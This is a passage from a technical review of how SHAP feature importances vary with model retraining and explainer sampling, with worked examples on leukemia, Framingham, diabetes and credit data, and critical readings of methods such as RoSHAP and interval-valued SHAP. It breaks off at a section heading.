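The formula works well for ratios above 0.5, but below that, where half of the pairs lie, it predicts more than twice the observed rate of reversals. The team calls this conservative because the formula overestimates reversals rather than underestimating them. The overestimate also means that the normal distribution is wrong for many of these pairs, probably because most models hardly use either feature. Both importances are then often exactly zero, and such ties don't count as reversals. On the breast cancer data, by contrast, 412 of the 435 differences passed a test for normality.

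### How many models to average

The same reasoning gives the number of models an average needs. Averaging $M$ independent models leaves $\Delta$ unchanged and reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. The probability that the average has the wrong order is then $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$. To keep it at or below 5%, $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma$ must be at least 1.645, so

$$M \ge 1.645^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

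With a ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ of 0.5, 11 models are enough. For perimeter and area, the ratio is 0.15, so it takes $2.71/0.0225$, or about 120 models. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of models needed, and if two features are exactly equal, no number is enough. The team suggests estimating $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ from five models, but with a ratio of 0.15, that estimate would be mostly noise.

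The paper's summary nevertheless promises that averaging at least 25 models brings the flip rate below 1%. This claim comes from simulated data, and the caption of the graph behind it refers to the variation of the importances, not to the flip rate. The other simulation in the same paper found flip rates of 3% to 4% with 25 models. For worst perimeter and worst area, the rate was still 29.8%:

| Models averaged | Reported flip rate | Formula with $\Delta/\sigma = 0.15$ |
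|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 44% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 42% |
| 5 | 43.8% | 37% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 32% |
| 25 | 29.8% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 14% |

For averages of up to 25 models, the reported rates are higher than the formula predicts. At 50, the rate drops to zero. Caraker and colleagues take this to mean that averaging has found the true order, with perimeter slightly ahead. But they drew all the averages from the same 50 models. If they drew without replacement, every average of 50 uses the whole pool and gives the same ranking, so the zero would only reflect the size of the pool. The rate for 25 is probably also too low, because two random halves of the pool share about half their models.

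Other evidence also suggests that the order is unsettled. The formula requires 120 models, the Z-test shows no significant difference with 50, and in the companion paper, DASH gave worst perimeter and worst area the same importance to three decimal places, 0.201. Training a second, independent set of 50 models would be a proper test. If the ratio really is 0.15, the averages from the two sets would rank the two features differently roughly a quarter of the time.

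## Gene expression data: estimating the spread of SHAP values by bootstrap retraining

The breast cancer data have about 19 tumors per feature. In gene expression data, the features usually far outnumber the patients, so a boosted model has many more ways to reach the same accuracy. A standard example is the leukemia data from *Molecular Classification of Cancer* (Golub, Slonim and colleagues, 1999). The version in common use has 72 patients and 7,129 probes, each measuring the activity of a gene. The task is to distinguish two types of leukemia that need different chemotherapy, lymphoblastic (47 patients) and myeloid (25 patients).

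The 2026 paper on RoSHAP, a method for ranking features by their SHAP values over many retrained models, trained XGBoost on three splits of these data into training and test patients. All three models classified every test patient correctly (a macro F1 of 1), but the genes ranked highest by SHAP values differed between models.

### Why many gene lists predict equally well

The likely reason is that many genes are almost equally good candidates for a tree's first split. In the first 38 patients studied by Golub and colleagues, 1,420 genes passed a cutoff for correlation with the type of leukemia. Only about 309 passed when the diagnoses were shuffled, so roughly 1,100 genes carried information beyond chance. Predictors that used from 10 to 200 of the best genes were all 100% accurate, excluding cases classified as uncertain.

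Unstable gene rankings were a problem before SHAP. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) studied why published lists of genes that predict the spread of breast cancer had so little in common. They took one published study's data on 96 patients and 5,852 genes and followed its method of ranking genes by their correlation with the outcome and keeping the top 70. On average, two lists shared 33.7 genes when they came from overlapping subsets of 77 patients, and 12.2 when they came from bootstrap samples of 77.

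Ein-Dor and colleagues did not use trees or Shapley values. The top genes had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with the outcome, and with 77 patients each correlation had a standard error of about 0.1, which is enough to change the ranks of hundreds of genes. They also found seven other groups of 70 genes that predicted as well as the top 70, including the genes ranked 701 to 770.

Biological plausibility does not help choose between such lists. *REDE* (2026) compares gene rankings across nine groups of cancer patients. The leading genes made biological sense within each group, but their exact ranks differed from group to group.

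### The bootstrap procedure

If one ranking is partly luck, an analyst can at least measure how much it varies. The bootstrap procedure for SHAP values has five steps:

1. Draw as many rows as the data set has, with replacement.
2. Refit the model to these rows with the same settings.
3. Compute SHAP values for the rows that the draw left out, and combine their absolute values into one importance per feature.
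4. Repeat the first three steps many times. RoSHAP's developers used 500 runs for the leukemia data.
5. Summarize the distribution of each feature's importance over the runs.

With tree models, many of these importances are exactly zero, because a feature that no tree splits on has a SHAP value of zero for every row. The XGBoost models for the leukemia data had 100 trees of depth 6. A tree of that depth has at most 63 splits, so each model had at most 6,300, fewer than the number of probes. The actual number must be far lower, because a tree needs far fewer than 63 splits to separate the patients. A linear model would give almost every gene some small weight, unless it had a penalty that removes features.

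The distribution for a typical gene is therefore a spike at zero plus a range of positive values, so its average can be misleading on its own. For example, a gene with an importance of 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half has an average of 0.5, a value that occurs in none of the runs. In the leukemia data, most genes ranked below eighth by RoSHAP contributed little or nothing.

### The RoSHAP score

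RoSHAP condenses each distribution into one number:

$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}.$$

Here $P_0$ is the share of runs in which the feature has zero importance, $m$ is its typical importance and $s$ is the standard deviation of its importance across runs. The fraction is $m$ times $m/s$, so it is larger for features with high typical importance and for features whose importance varies little relative to its size.

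This example uses two invented genes and five runs. Gene A has larger SHAP values than gene B, but they vary more between runs. For each gene, the mean equals the median, so either can serve as $m$.

| Gene | Importance in five runs | $P_0$ | $m$ | $s$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.2 | 4 | 2.83 | 4.5 |
| B | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 | 12.7 |

Ranking by average importance would put A first, but RoSHAP puts B first by a wide margin. How much weight to give steadiness is a choice, and RoSHAP can give it too much. A third gene with an importance of 0.5 in every run, give or take 0.01, would score 25 and rank above both, although its importance is only a sixth of B's.

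A test of the RoSHAP score used simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, of which only 10 affected the outcome. One ordinary SHAP run ranked four of those 10 features in its top 12 and gave the strongest of the 10 an importance of zero. RoSHAP ranked eight of them in the top 12, both with 10 bootstrap runs and with 1,000.

If a model misses a signal in 30% of runs, the chance that ten independent runs all miss it is about six in a million. Ten runs are therefore enough to find such a feature, but they measure its spread only roughly. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation estimated from ten values is uncertain by about 24%, and the score divides by this estimate, $s$.

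### Feature selection on real data

The true signals in real data are unknown, so the developers measured how well a model predicts using only the top-ranked features. They compared RoSHAP with four other rankings: ordinary SHAP, gain, information gain and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs for similar inputs.

The leukemia comparison used the top 1 to 15 genes from each method. RoSHAP's genes gave strong accuracy and F1 scores, and performed about as well as the other methods' genes on two other measures. All the methods performed about equally well at recognizing musks in a data set of 6,598 molecular shapes with 166 features. RoSHAP was competitive, without a clear lead, at selecting Wi-Fi access points for locating a phone inside a building.

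These results are little evidence of whether RoSHAP finds the right features. About 1,100 genes carry information on the type of leukemia, so many wrong lists would also predict well. The comparison is also between RoSHAP, which uses hundreds of refitted models, and single runs. Averaging ordinary SHAP importances over the same refitted models might have done just as well, as plain averaging often did for Caraker and colleagues.

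### Many rows, one model

To save computing time, RoSHAP's developers prove that a feature's importance is approximately normally distributed when there are many rows, so an analyst needs only enough runs to estimate a mean and a standard deviation. In the proof, row $i$ contributes zero with probability $w_i$ and otherwise a positive amount $H_i$. The importance is the sum over all rows, with mean $\sum_i (1-w_i)\,\mathbb{E}(H_i)$. The central limit theorem applies if the rows contribute independently and no small group of rows dominates the variance. In the leukemia data, a small group did dominate, so the developers estimated the importance distributions directly with a smoothed histogram.

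The first condition is the more doubtful one, because a single fitted model explains all the rows in a run. If the model never splits on a gene, the gene's contribution is zero for every row. Suppose there are 200 rows, and a gene contributes 1 to each row with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If the rows are independent, the sum has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 7. If the model instead uses the gene for all rows with probability 1/2 and for none otherwise, the sum is 200 or 0, and the standard deviation is 100.

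In general, the variance of the importance $U$ over refitted models $f$ has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(U) = \mathbb{E}\,[\operatorname{Var}(U \mid f)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}\,[U \mid f]).$$

The first part comes from the choice of rows to explain and grows in proportion to the number of rows. The second comes from differences between the models and grows with the square of that number, so it dominates when there are many rows. The second part also need not be normally distributed. For the twin fever-and-cough trees, the distribution of fever's path-dependent importance over many retrainings has two peaks, near 26 and 16.4, however many patients the analyst explains.

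The problem is less serious if the analyst computes $s$ from the refitted models, because their spread includes both parts. The only doubtful assumption is then the bell shape, and a plot of the importances from a few hundred runs would show two peaks.

### What a bootstrap sample leaves out

A bootstrap sample of $n$ rows leaves out any given row with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, which is about 37% unless $n$ is very small. Each refitted leukemia model therefore trains on about 46 different patients instead of 72, with some counted two or three times. The SHAP values probably vary more across these models than they would across models each trained on 72 new patients. The procedure explains the predictions for the other 26 or so patients, who also change from run to run, which adds more variation.

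Ein-Dor and colleagues made gene lists from subsets of 77 patients and from bootstrap samples. Any two subsets shared at least 58 patients, which makes their lists look too similar. Each bootstrap sample had only about 53 different patients, which probably makes those lists look too different. The overlap between lists from two fresh groups of 77 patients could lie between the overlaps found with the two methods.

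Retraining a random forest on a bootstrap sample resamples the rows twice, because each tree then draws its own bootstrap sample. As a result, a tree sees only about 47% of the original rows. In *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest regression*, Ishwaran and Lu also point out that one copy of a duplicated row can be in a tree's training sample while another is in the data held out to test that tree. This makes permutation importance unreliable, because it is calculated from the held-out rows. SHAP values for rows that the outer bootstrap left out avoid the problem, but an analyst who holds out part of a bootstrap sample to decide when to stop boosting would run into it.

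Drawing fewer rows without replacement removes the duplicates. If each subsample has $b$ of the $n$ rows, Ishwaran and Lu multiply the variance across subsamples by $b/n$ to estimate the variance at full size. With a quarter of the rows, this halves the standard deviation. The correction assumes that a model trained on few rows behaves like a noisier version of the full model, which is doubtful when a quarter of the data is 18 patients.

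Duplicates can also create associations. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated categorical features unrelated to the outcome and found that bootstrap samples made them look related to it. The effect was strongest for features with many categories and disappeared with subsampling. They reported that it does not affect data in which all features are continuous, as in most gene expression studies.

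Neither kind of resampling can correct a chance correlation in the original sample. In 600 rows, the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the outcome has a standard error of about 0.04. Among 990 irrelevant features, the largest correlation will be around 0.14 by chance. In bootstrap samples from these rows, that feature's correlation scatters around 0.14 rather than zero, so the feature looks useful in nearly every run. RoSHAP would give it a higher score for this consistency. In the developers' simulation, four of the 12 top-ranked features had no effect.

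The random seed can have a similar effect. The developers fixed the seed for their models and leave model randomness to future work. Their XGBoost settings let the program use only 60% of the genes at a time. If every refit starts from the same seed, the first tree may have access to the same 60% in all 500 runs, and a gene outside that set could never be used in the first tree. Changing the seed along with the rows takes no extra computation.

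### From a score to a range of ranks

A RoSHAP score ranks a feature without a margin of error, so a reader cannot tell whether the third and fourth genes really differ. The refitted models can also show how much each feature's rank varies. *Anthropometrics, physical fitness, and sport-specific performance of young German canoe sprint athletes* reports this range for each feature. The researchers refitted an XGBoost model of later success on 200 bootstrap samples and ranked its 12 features by mean absolute SHAP value each time. The time over 2,000 meters on the water had a median rank of 1, and its rank was 1 or 2 in the middle 95% of runs. Sitting height was among the three most influential features in the original analysis, but its median rank in the bootstrap was 6, with a range from 2 to 11. Some of this spread comes from the explanations rather than the refitting, because the researchers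 estimated the Shapley values by sampling and used only 30 athletes per run.

Such a range describes how much a feature's rank varies between bootstrap samples, and it isn't guaranteed to contain the feature's population rank 95% of the time. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) gives confidence intervals that hold for all ranks at once, but only for one fixed model, so they account for uncertainty from the choice of explained rows but not from retraining. Other methods aim to provide confidence intervals for population values or, as in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, intervals that need no retraining.

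Applied studies often report a simpler number, the share of runs in which a feature is selected. In *A transparent 13-gene transcriptomic candidate signature for cervical neoplastic spectrum*, five of the 13 genes were in all 50 refitted models, while the least stable one was in 38%. A model with only the five stable genes predicted about as well as one with all 13. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a random case above a random non-case, was 0.931, compared with 0.924 for the 13-gene model. The researchers caution that they chose the five genes using the same data.

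The meaning of these shares depends on how the resampling is done. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* retrains its model on 100 bootstrap samples and counts how often each feature is in the top ten, so changes of order within the top ten do not affect the count. *A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk* reports that the top five features of an XGBoost model were present in 98.3% of bootstrap runs. Such a figure is evidence of stability under retraining only if each run refits the model, because resampling the explained patients does not change the trees.

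"Bootstrap" training does not always involve resampling with replacement. *Unravelling TPX2-centered co-expression networks as key drivers of aggressive prostate cancer* uses the term for training LightGBM 8,192 times on gene expression data, each time with a new seed and a new random split that assigned 80% of the samples to training. The study then averaged the SHAP values, which steadies the ranking but discards the information about their spread.

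### Blood pressure in a clinical risk model

Feature rankings by SHAP value can change greatly when a model is retrained, even with few features and thousands of patients. *Bootstrapping-based regularisation for reducing individual prediction instability in clinical risk prediction models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) describes an ensemble of neural networks rather than trees, each with two hidden layers and trained on a different bootstrap sample. The networks predicted coronary heart disease in 4,434 participants of the Framingham Heart Study from six features: sex, age, cholesterol, body mass index, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The two blood pressures were the most important features by SHAP value in one network but ranked at the bottom in some of the others.

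As with DASH, the averages of the members' SHAP values explain an ensemble's averaged prediction, so the ensemble has one explanation even when its members use the features differently. Matijevic and Yau conclude from these differences that ensembles give stable predictions but are less interpretable, which seems too pessimistic.

Their alternative is a single network that stays close to the bootstrap models. Training minimizes the usual loss plus a penalty,

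$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_b\,\bigl|\log f_b(x_i) - \log f(x_i)\bigr|,$$

where $f$ is the network in training, $f_b$ is a network fitted to a bootstrap sample, $N$ is the number of patients and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On the Framingham data, this reduced the average distance between a patient's predicted risk and the median of the bootstrap predictions from 8.8 to 5.7 percentage points, with no substantial loss of accuracy. The full ensemble came closer still.

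The evidence on explanations is weaker. Matijevic and Yau compared the SHAP values of the penalized network with those of an ordinary one and found rank correlations of 0.92 for the Framingham data, 0.86 for heart attack patients and 0.53 for seriously ill hospital patients. The abstract gives slightly higher figures for the first two. These correlations measure how much the penalty changes an explanation. To test whether it makes explanations more stable, one would have to train the penalized network on several samples and compare the resulting SHAP values. The same test could be run on boosted trees, since boosting needs only the derivatives of the loss with respect to the predictions and could in principle use a smoothed version of the penalty.

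## Two diabetes patients: bounding the change without retraining

Bootstrapping requires refitting the model hundreds of times, and most of the results so far concern feature rankings for a whole data set. A doctor may want to know how much to trust the explanation of one patient's prediction. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, a 2026 paper by Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, gives a range for each SHAP value of a single prediction without retraining. The method keeps the splits of the fitted tree, adds a few imaginary training rows of unknown class, and computes how far each SHAP value could move.

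Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021) had earlier proposed a method that also produces intervals, in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*. It is for classifiers that output a set of possible probability distributions, and it credits a feature for bringing the output closer to the final prediction. The resulting values can differ from ordinary SHAP values, so the intervals may not contain the ordinary value for a tree. Zhu and colleagues wanted intervals that always contain it.

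### SHAP values as weighted sums of leaf values

For any set $S$ of known features, let $q_\ell(S)$ be the probability of ending up in leaf $\ell$. The value function is the average of the leaf values $w_\ell$ with these probabilities as weights. SHAP values are sums of differences between such averages, so they are also linear in the leaf values:

$$\phi_i = \sum_\ell a_{i,\ell}\,w_\ell, \qquad a_{i,\ell} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[q_\ell(S \cup \{i\}) - q_\ell(S)\bigr].$$

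The weight $a_{i,\ell}$ is the average amount by which knowing feature $i$ raises the probability of reaching leaf $\ell$. It depends on the splits, the patient and the value function, but not on the leaf values.

In the three-leaf tree for fever and cough, suppose the output of 80 is a risk in percent, so 320 of the 400 training patients with both symptoms had the disease. For a patient with both symptoms, path-dependent TreeSHAP has these weights:

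| Leaf | Training rows | Leaf value | Weight for fever | Weight for cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fever | 500 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fever, no cough | 100 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Fever and cough | 400 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Fever's SHAP value is 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, the same 36 points as before. If the risk in the no-fever leaf rose from 0 to 0.1, fever's value would drop by 0.05, even though this patient never reaches that leaf. Each column of weights sums to zero because the probabilities of reaching the leaves always sum to one.

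### How far a leaf value can move

Suppose $n$ of the $N$ training rows in a leaf belong to the class of interest, so the leaf value is $n/N$. If $m$ more rows of unknown class fall into the leaf, its value could be anywhere in the interval

$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\; \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right].$$

The lower end is the leaf's class fraction if none of the new rows belong to the class, and the upper end is the fraction if all of them do. With 20 of 60 rows in the class and one new row, the interval is 20/61 to 21/61, or 0.328 to 0.344. For $N$ training rows and $m$ new rows, the width is $m/(N+m)$, so new rows can change small leaves the most. One new row gives a leaf with five training rows an interval of width 1/6.

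The same formula appears in Peter Walley's 1996 imprecise Dirichlet model. In his example, which the R tutorial *Imprecise Dirichlet Model* reproduces, one of six marbles drawn from a bag is red. With two imaginary extra draws, the probability of red is between 0.125 and 0.375. Walley recommended one or two extra observations. Zhu and colleagues also use small numbers, but they share a total of $s$ rows among all the leaves.

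### Finding the worst placement

The user chooses $s$, and the method looks for the placement of the $s$ rows that moves a SHAP value the most. For the lower end of a feature's interval, leaves with a positive weight should have lower values and leaves with a negative weight should have higher ones. A leaf value can fall by at most $w_\ell$ or rise by at most $1 - w_\ell$, and $m_\ell$ new rows move it by a fraction $m_\ell/(N_\ell+m_\ell)$ of that distance. The total drop in the SHAP value is therefore

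$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,\frac{m_\ell}{N_\ell+m_\ell},$$

where $\alpha_\ell$ is the size of the weight times the distance available. Trying every placement can take a long time. Six rows can fall into 64 leaves in about 120 million ways.

A greedy rule finds the best placement in at most $s$ passes over the leaves. It places one row at a time, always in the leaf where the next row has the largest effect. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with four leaves and invented values of $\alpha$. The table gives the drop from each further row in a leaf, in thousandths:

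| Leaf | Training rows | $\alpha$ | First new row | Second new row | Third new row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.60 | 9.84 | 9.52 | 9.22 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.45 | 8.82 | 8.48 | 8.16 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.30 | 9.68 | 9.07 | 8.52 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.50 | 9.80 | 9.43 | 9.07 |

With six rows to place, the rule puts three in leaf 1, one in leaf 3 and two in leaf 4, for a total drop of 0.0575. No placement gives a larger drop, because this one uses the six largest numbers in the table. The rule can always reach the largest numbers because they decrease from left to right, so it never has to take a smaller effect before a larger one. Svanberg's *On marginal allocation* proves that the rule is optimal for any total that is a sum of separate terms with diminishing gains.

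The upper end of the interval needs a separate run, as does each feature. For fever in the three-leaf tree with $s = 2$, the interval is 0.358 to 0.361. The value is lowest if both new patients have the disease but no fever, and highest if both have the disease and a fever but no cough.

Zhu and colleagues call this version pessimistic. Their averaging version places the rows at random, for example in proportion to the number of training rows in each leaf, and averages the ends of the resulting intervals. In the four-leaf example, the average drop is 0.0558. The averaging version still assumes the worst class for every new row, but its interval is not a bound, because an unlucky placement can move the SHAP value outside it.

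For a single tree, the pessimistic interval is the exact range for new rows that change only the leaf values. The method does not update the probabilities of reaching the leaves, although real new rows would also change the covers.

For random forests, the pessimistic interval is only approximate. A new row falls into one leaf of every tree, and some combinations of leaves are impossible, such as a leaf that requires a fever and a leaf that requires no fever. An exact solution would have to combine all the trees into one enormous tree. Zhu's team instead picks the worst leaf in each tree separately, even if no patient could reach them all. This can make the interval too wide but never too narrow. The corresponding shortcut for the averaging version can be wrong in either direction.

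### The two patients

The diabetes data, from OpenML, describe 768 women of Pima Indian heritage aged 21 or older. The eight features include blood glucose two hours into a glucose tolerance test, body mass index (BMI), age and a pedigree score for family history. Zhu's team trained a tree of depth 6, which was right for 76% of the test patients. They explained two of its predictions with $s = 2$.

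The first patient is 21 years old, with a glucose level of 108 and a BMI of 25.2, and the tree predicts no diabetes. The second is 51, with a glucose level of 166 and a BMI of 25.8, and the tree predicts diabetes. The intervals below are for absolute values:

| Patient | Feature | SHAP value | Pessimistic interval | Averaging interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Glucose | −0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 | 0.135 to 0.138 |
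| First | BMI | −0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 | 0.128 to 0.131 |
| First | Age | −0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 | 0.057 to 0.060 |
| First | Pedigree | −0.021 | 0.019 to 0.022 | 0.021 to 0.021 |
| Second | Glucose | +0.357 | 0.334 to 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.359 |
| Second | Pedigree | +0.108 | 0.099 to 0.114 | 0.107 to 0.109 |
| Second | BMI | −0.093 | 0.084 to 0.095 | 0.092 to 0.094 |
| Second | Age | +0.029 | 0.027 to 0.034 | 0.028 to 0.030 |

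For the first patient, the pessimistic intervals of glucose and BMI overlap between 0.133 and 0.135, so either could be the most important feature. Both are well above age, so a doctor can still say that glucose and BMI were the two main reasons for the prediction. The averaging intervals do not overlap, and glucose ranks first.

For the second patient, glucose clearly ranks first. Pedigree stays ahead of BMI, but their intervals are only 0.004 apart, and a slightly larger $s$ might make them overlap.

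Overlapping intervals do not prove that the order of glucose and BMI can change. For the first patient, glucose leads BMI by 0.007. Its SHAP value can fall by at most 0.004 and BMI's can rise by at most 0.005, but the two new rows that lower glucose's value the most may not be the ones that raise BMI's the most, so the order may be more secure than the intervals suggest. A sharper test would apply the greedy rule to the difference between the two SHAP values, which is also a weighted sum of leaf values. Zhu and colleagues describe this test but leave studying it in detail to future work.

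### Comparison with 100 bootstrap retrainings

To test whether the intervals reflect how SHAP values change with retraining, Zhu's team refitted each model on 100 bootstrap samples. For every test patient, they recorded the gap between each feature's highest and lowest SHAP values across these refits, then computed the rank correlation between these gaps and the widths of the pessimistic intervals. The last column of the table separately compares a forest's confidence in a prediction with the average width of its intervals.

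| Data | Features | Bootstrap spread, single tree | Bootstrap spread, forest | Confidence, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.57 | 0.83 | −0.74 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.36 | 0.92 | −0.46 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 34 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.65 |
| Mortality | 79 | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.72 |

The method is good at predicting which features' SHAP values will vary most between retrained forests, but mediocre at doing so for single trees. One likely reason is that a single tree does not use many of the features. A feature the tree never splits on has a weight of zero in every leaf, so its interval has zero width for any $s$, even though a retrained tree may use it. Few features go unused in a forest of 100 trees.

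The correlations do not show that the intervals are wide enough, because a rank correlation would be the same if every interval were ten times as wide. At $s = 2$, the intervals are probably much too narrow to cover the changes caused by retraining. In the leaf with 20 of 60 rows in the class, the sampling error in the leaf value is about 0.06, but the two new rows could move that value by only about 0.02, even if both fell into the leaf. Zhu's team does not report how many of the bootstrap SHAP values were inside the intervals.

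Ranking the features by absolute SHAP value is simpler and might predict the bootstrap spread about as well as the intervals do. Features with large SHAP values tend to have large weights, which widen their intervals, and they also have more room to vary between retrainings. The experiments do not compare the two methods.

The intervals were wider for less confident predictions, as Zhu's team expected. The team measured confidence as the difference between the two class probabilities, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty. The result does not follow directly from the formula. For a given placement of the new rows, the width of a leaf's interval depends only on the numbers of old and new rows, not on whether the leaf's value is near 0.5 or 1. Predictions for patients near the decision boundary may depend more on small leaves, which would make their explanations more fragile.

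Zhu and colleagues also use the end of the interval closest to zero to discount features with spurious importance.

### When the splits change

Keeping the splits is reasonable if the hospital would keep them too. Zhu's team argues that clinicians may need a long time to understand a tree's structure, so it can be better to keep that structure until new data make retraining necessary. The intervals then describe how the explanation might change if the hospital updated only the leaf values.

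Full retraining can replace the splits. On the symmetric fever-and-cough data, about half of the bootstrap samples give a tree with cough at the root. In that tree, fever's path-dependent SHAP value is 0.12, well outside the interval of 0.358 to 0.361 from the tree with fever at the root.

Removing even one row can change the splits. In *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018) removed single rows from census data and ranked them by their effect on the predictions for test cases. They compared the ranking from full retraining with one from updating only the leaf values. The agreement score, where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 for rows whose removal left the splits unchanged and 0.10 for rows whose removal changed them.

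However, ignoring changes in the splits can also filter out noise. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) compared ways to find groups of training rows with a large joint effect on a prediction. In tests on 22 data sets, methods that kept the splits found better groups than retraining without one row at a time. Both studies measured effects on predictions rather than on SHAP values, but they suggest why the intervals can rank features by sensitivity without bounding the actual changes.

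Both studies also used boosted trees, which Zhu's team did not test. A boosted model's SHAP values are also weighted sums of leaf values, but the leaf interval assumes that each leaf value is a share of training rows. In boosting, each leaf value is a correction to the earlier trees' predictions, and changing it alters the residuals for all later trees.

For random forests, *Partial Order in Chaos* gives a bound that does allow for different splits. It starts with a pool of, say, 1,000 trees and considers every forest that contains at least $m$ of them. A forest's SHAP value is the average of its trees' values, so the lowest possible value is the average of the $m$ smallest, and the highest is the average of the $m$ largest. Laberge and colleagues applied this to census data on income with $m = 798$, the smallest number for which they could guarantee an error rate of at most 17% on the test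 data. For one person with a high predicted income, education ranked first and being married second in every such forest, but the order of age, occupation and working hours varied.

If half of the 1,000 trees gave fever a SHAP value of 0.36 and the other half gave it 0.12, its value in a forest of at least 798 trees would be between 0.21 and 0.27. Cough would have the same range, so the bound would not rank either symptom above the other, which is correct when their roles are symmetric. The bound accounts for chance in which trees end up in the forest, but not for a new sample of patients, because all 1,000 trees come from the same training set.

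## Credit decisions: telling retraining apart from sampling in the explainer

A lender that explains the same refusal twice may give different reasons each time, either because it retrained the model in between or because the explainer, the program that computes the SHAP values, made different random choices. Many explainers fill in unknown features from a random sample of background rows, and some also sample the sets of known features instead of evaluating all of them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes by changing one random seed at a time.

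Applicant 187 in the German Credit data is an example of how much the explainer can matter. A neural network put the probability of bad credit risk at 94%. Hwang and colleagues left the network unchanged and explained this prediction five times, with 100 new background rows each time:

| Feature | SHAP values | Ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
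| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Duration of the loan | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

No two runs had the same top three features for this applicant, who is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

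### Measuring disagreement about the top reasons

A common measure of disagreement is the Euclidean distance between two explanations, the square root of the summed squared differences between their SHAP values. It can miss changes that matter to an applicant. Here are three invented explanations of one prediction, in percentage points:

| Feature | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 5.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
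| Savings | 5.1 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Duration | 5.0 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Credit amount | 4.8 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Credit history | 4.7 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Employment | 4.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

All three add up to 29.4. The first and second differ by 0.4 points per feature, a distance of 0.98, but have no top-three features in common. The third is five times as far from the first, at 4.90, but has all six features in the same order.

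Top-k overlap is the number of features that two top-k lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Balfaqih and Arief used it for the top five features. For top-three lists, it is 1 if the lists share all three features, 0.5 if they share two, 0.2 if they share one and 0 if they share none. The order of features within each list does not affect it.

Rank-biased overlap compares whole rankings and gives the top the most weight. Let $A_m$ be the share of features that two rankings have in common among their top $m$. For complete rankings of $d$ features,

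$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{m=1}^{d} p^{\,m-1} A_m + p^{\,d},$$

where $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the weights decline. Hwang and colleagues set it to $1 - 1/d$. For the first and second explanations, the shares are 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the rank-biased overlap is 0.51. It is this high because both rankings contain the same six features, so they must agree more and more toward the bottom. The top-three overlap of 0 better reflects what an applicant would see in a notice with three reasons.

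### One seed at a time

The study used two credit data sets, German Credit and Give Me Some Credit, along with the Pima diabetes data and census data on income. On each, Hwang's team trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost models and two kinds of neural network. To measure the effect of retraining, they compared five models trained with different seeds while keeping the explainer's seed fixed. To measure the effect of the explainer's sampling, they kept one model and drew five different sets of 100 background rows. Five runs give ten pairs to compare for every test case.

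Retraining generally caused more disagreement than sampling in the explainer on the two smaller data sets, German Credit and diabetes, with exceptions for some models. Sampling caused more on the two larger ones. This is probably because more training data make retrained models more alike, while a sample of 100 background rows is equally noisy for any size of training set. If so, the result for large data sets depends heavily on the choice of 100 rows.

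For one of the neural networks, a transformer for tabular data, two runs of the explainer gave different top-three features in 28% of comparisons on German Credit and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. The top feature differed in 43% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit. With 1,600 background rows, the top-three disagreement on that dataset fell from 49% to 19%.

Explanations could be unstable even for confident predictions. These predictions often had several small SHAP values close together, so slight noise could reorder them. Uncertain predictions generally had larger differences between SHAP values.

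### How much of this applies to TreeSHAP

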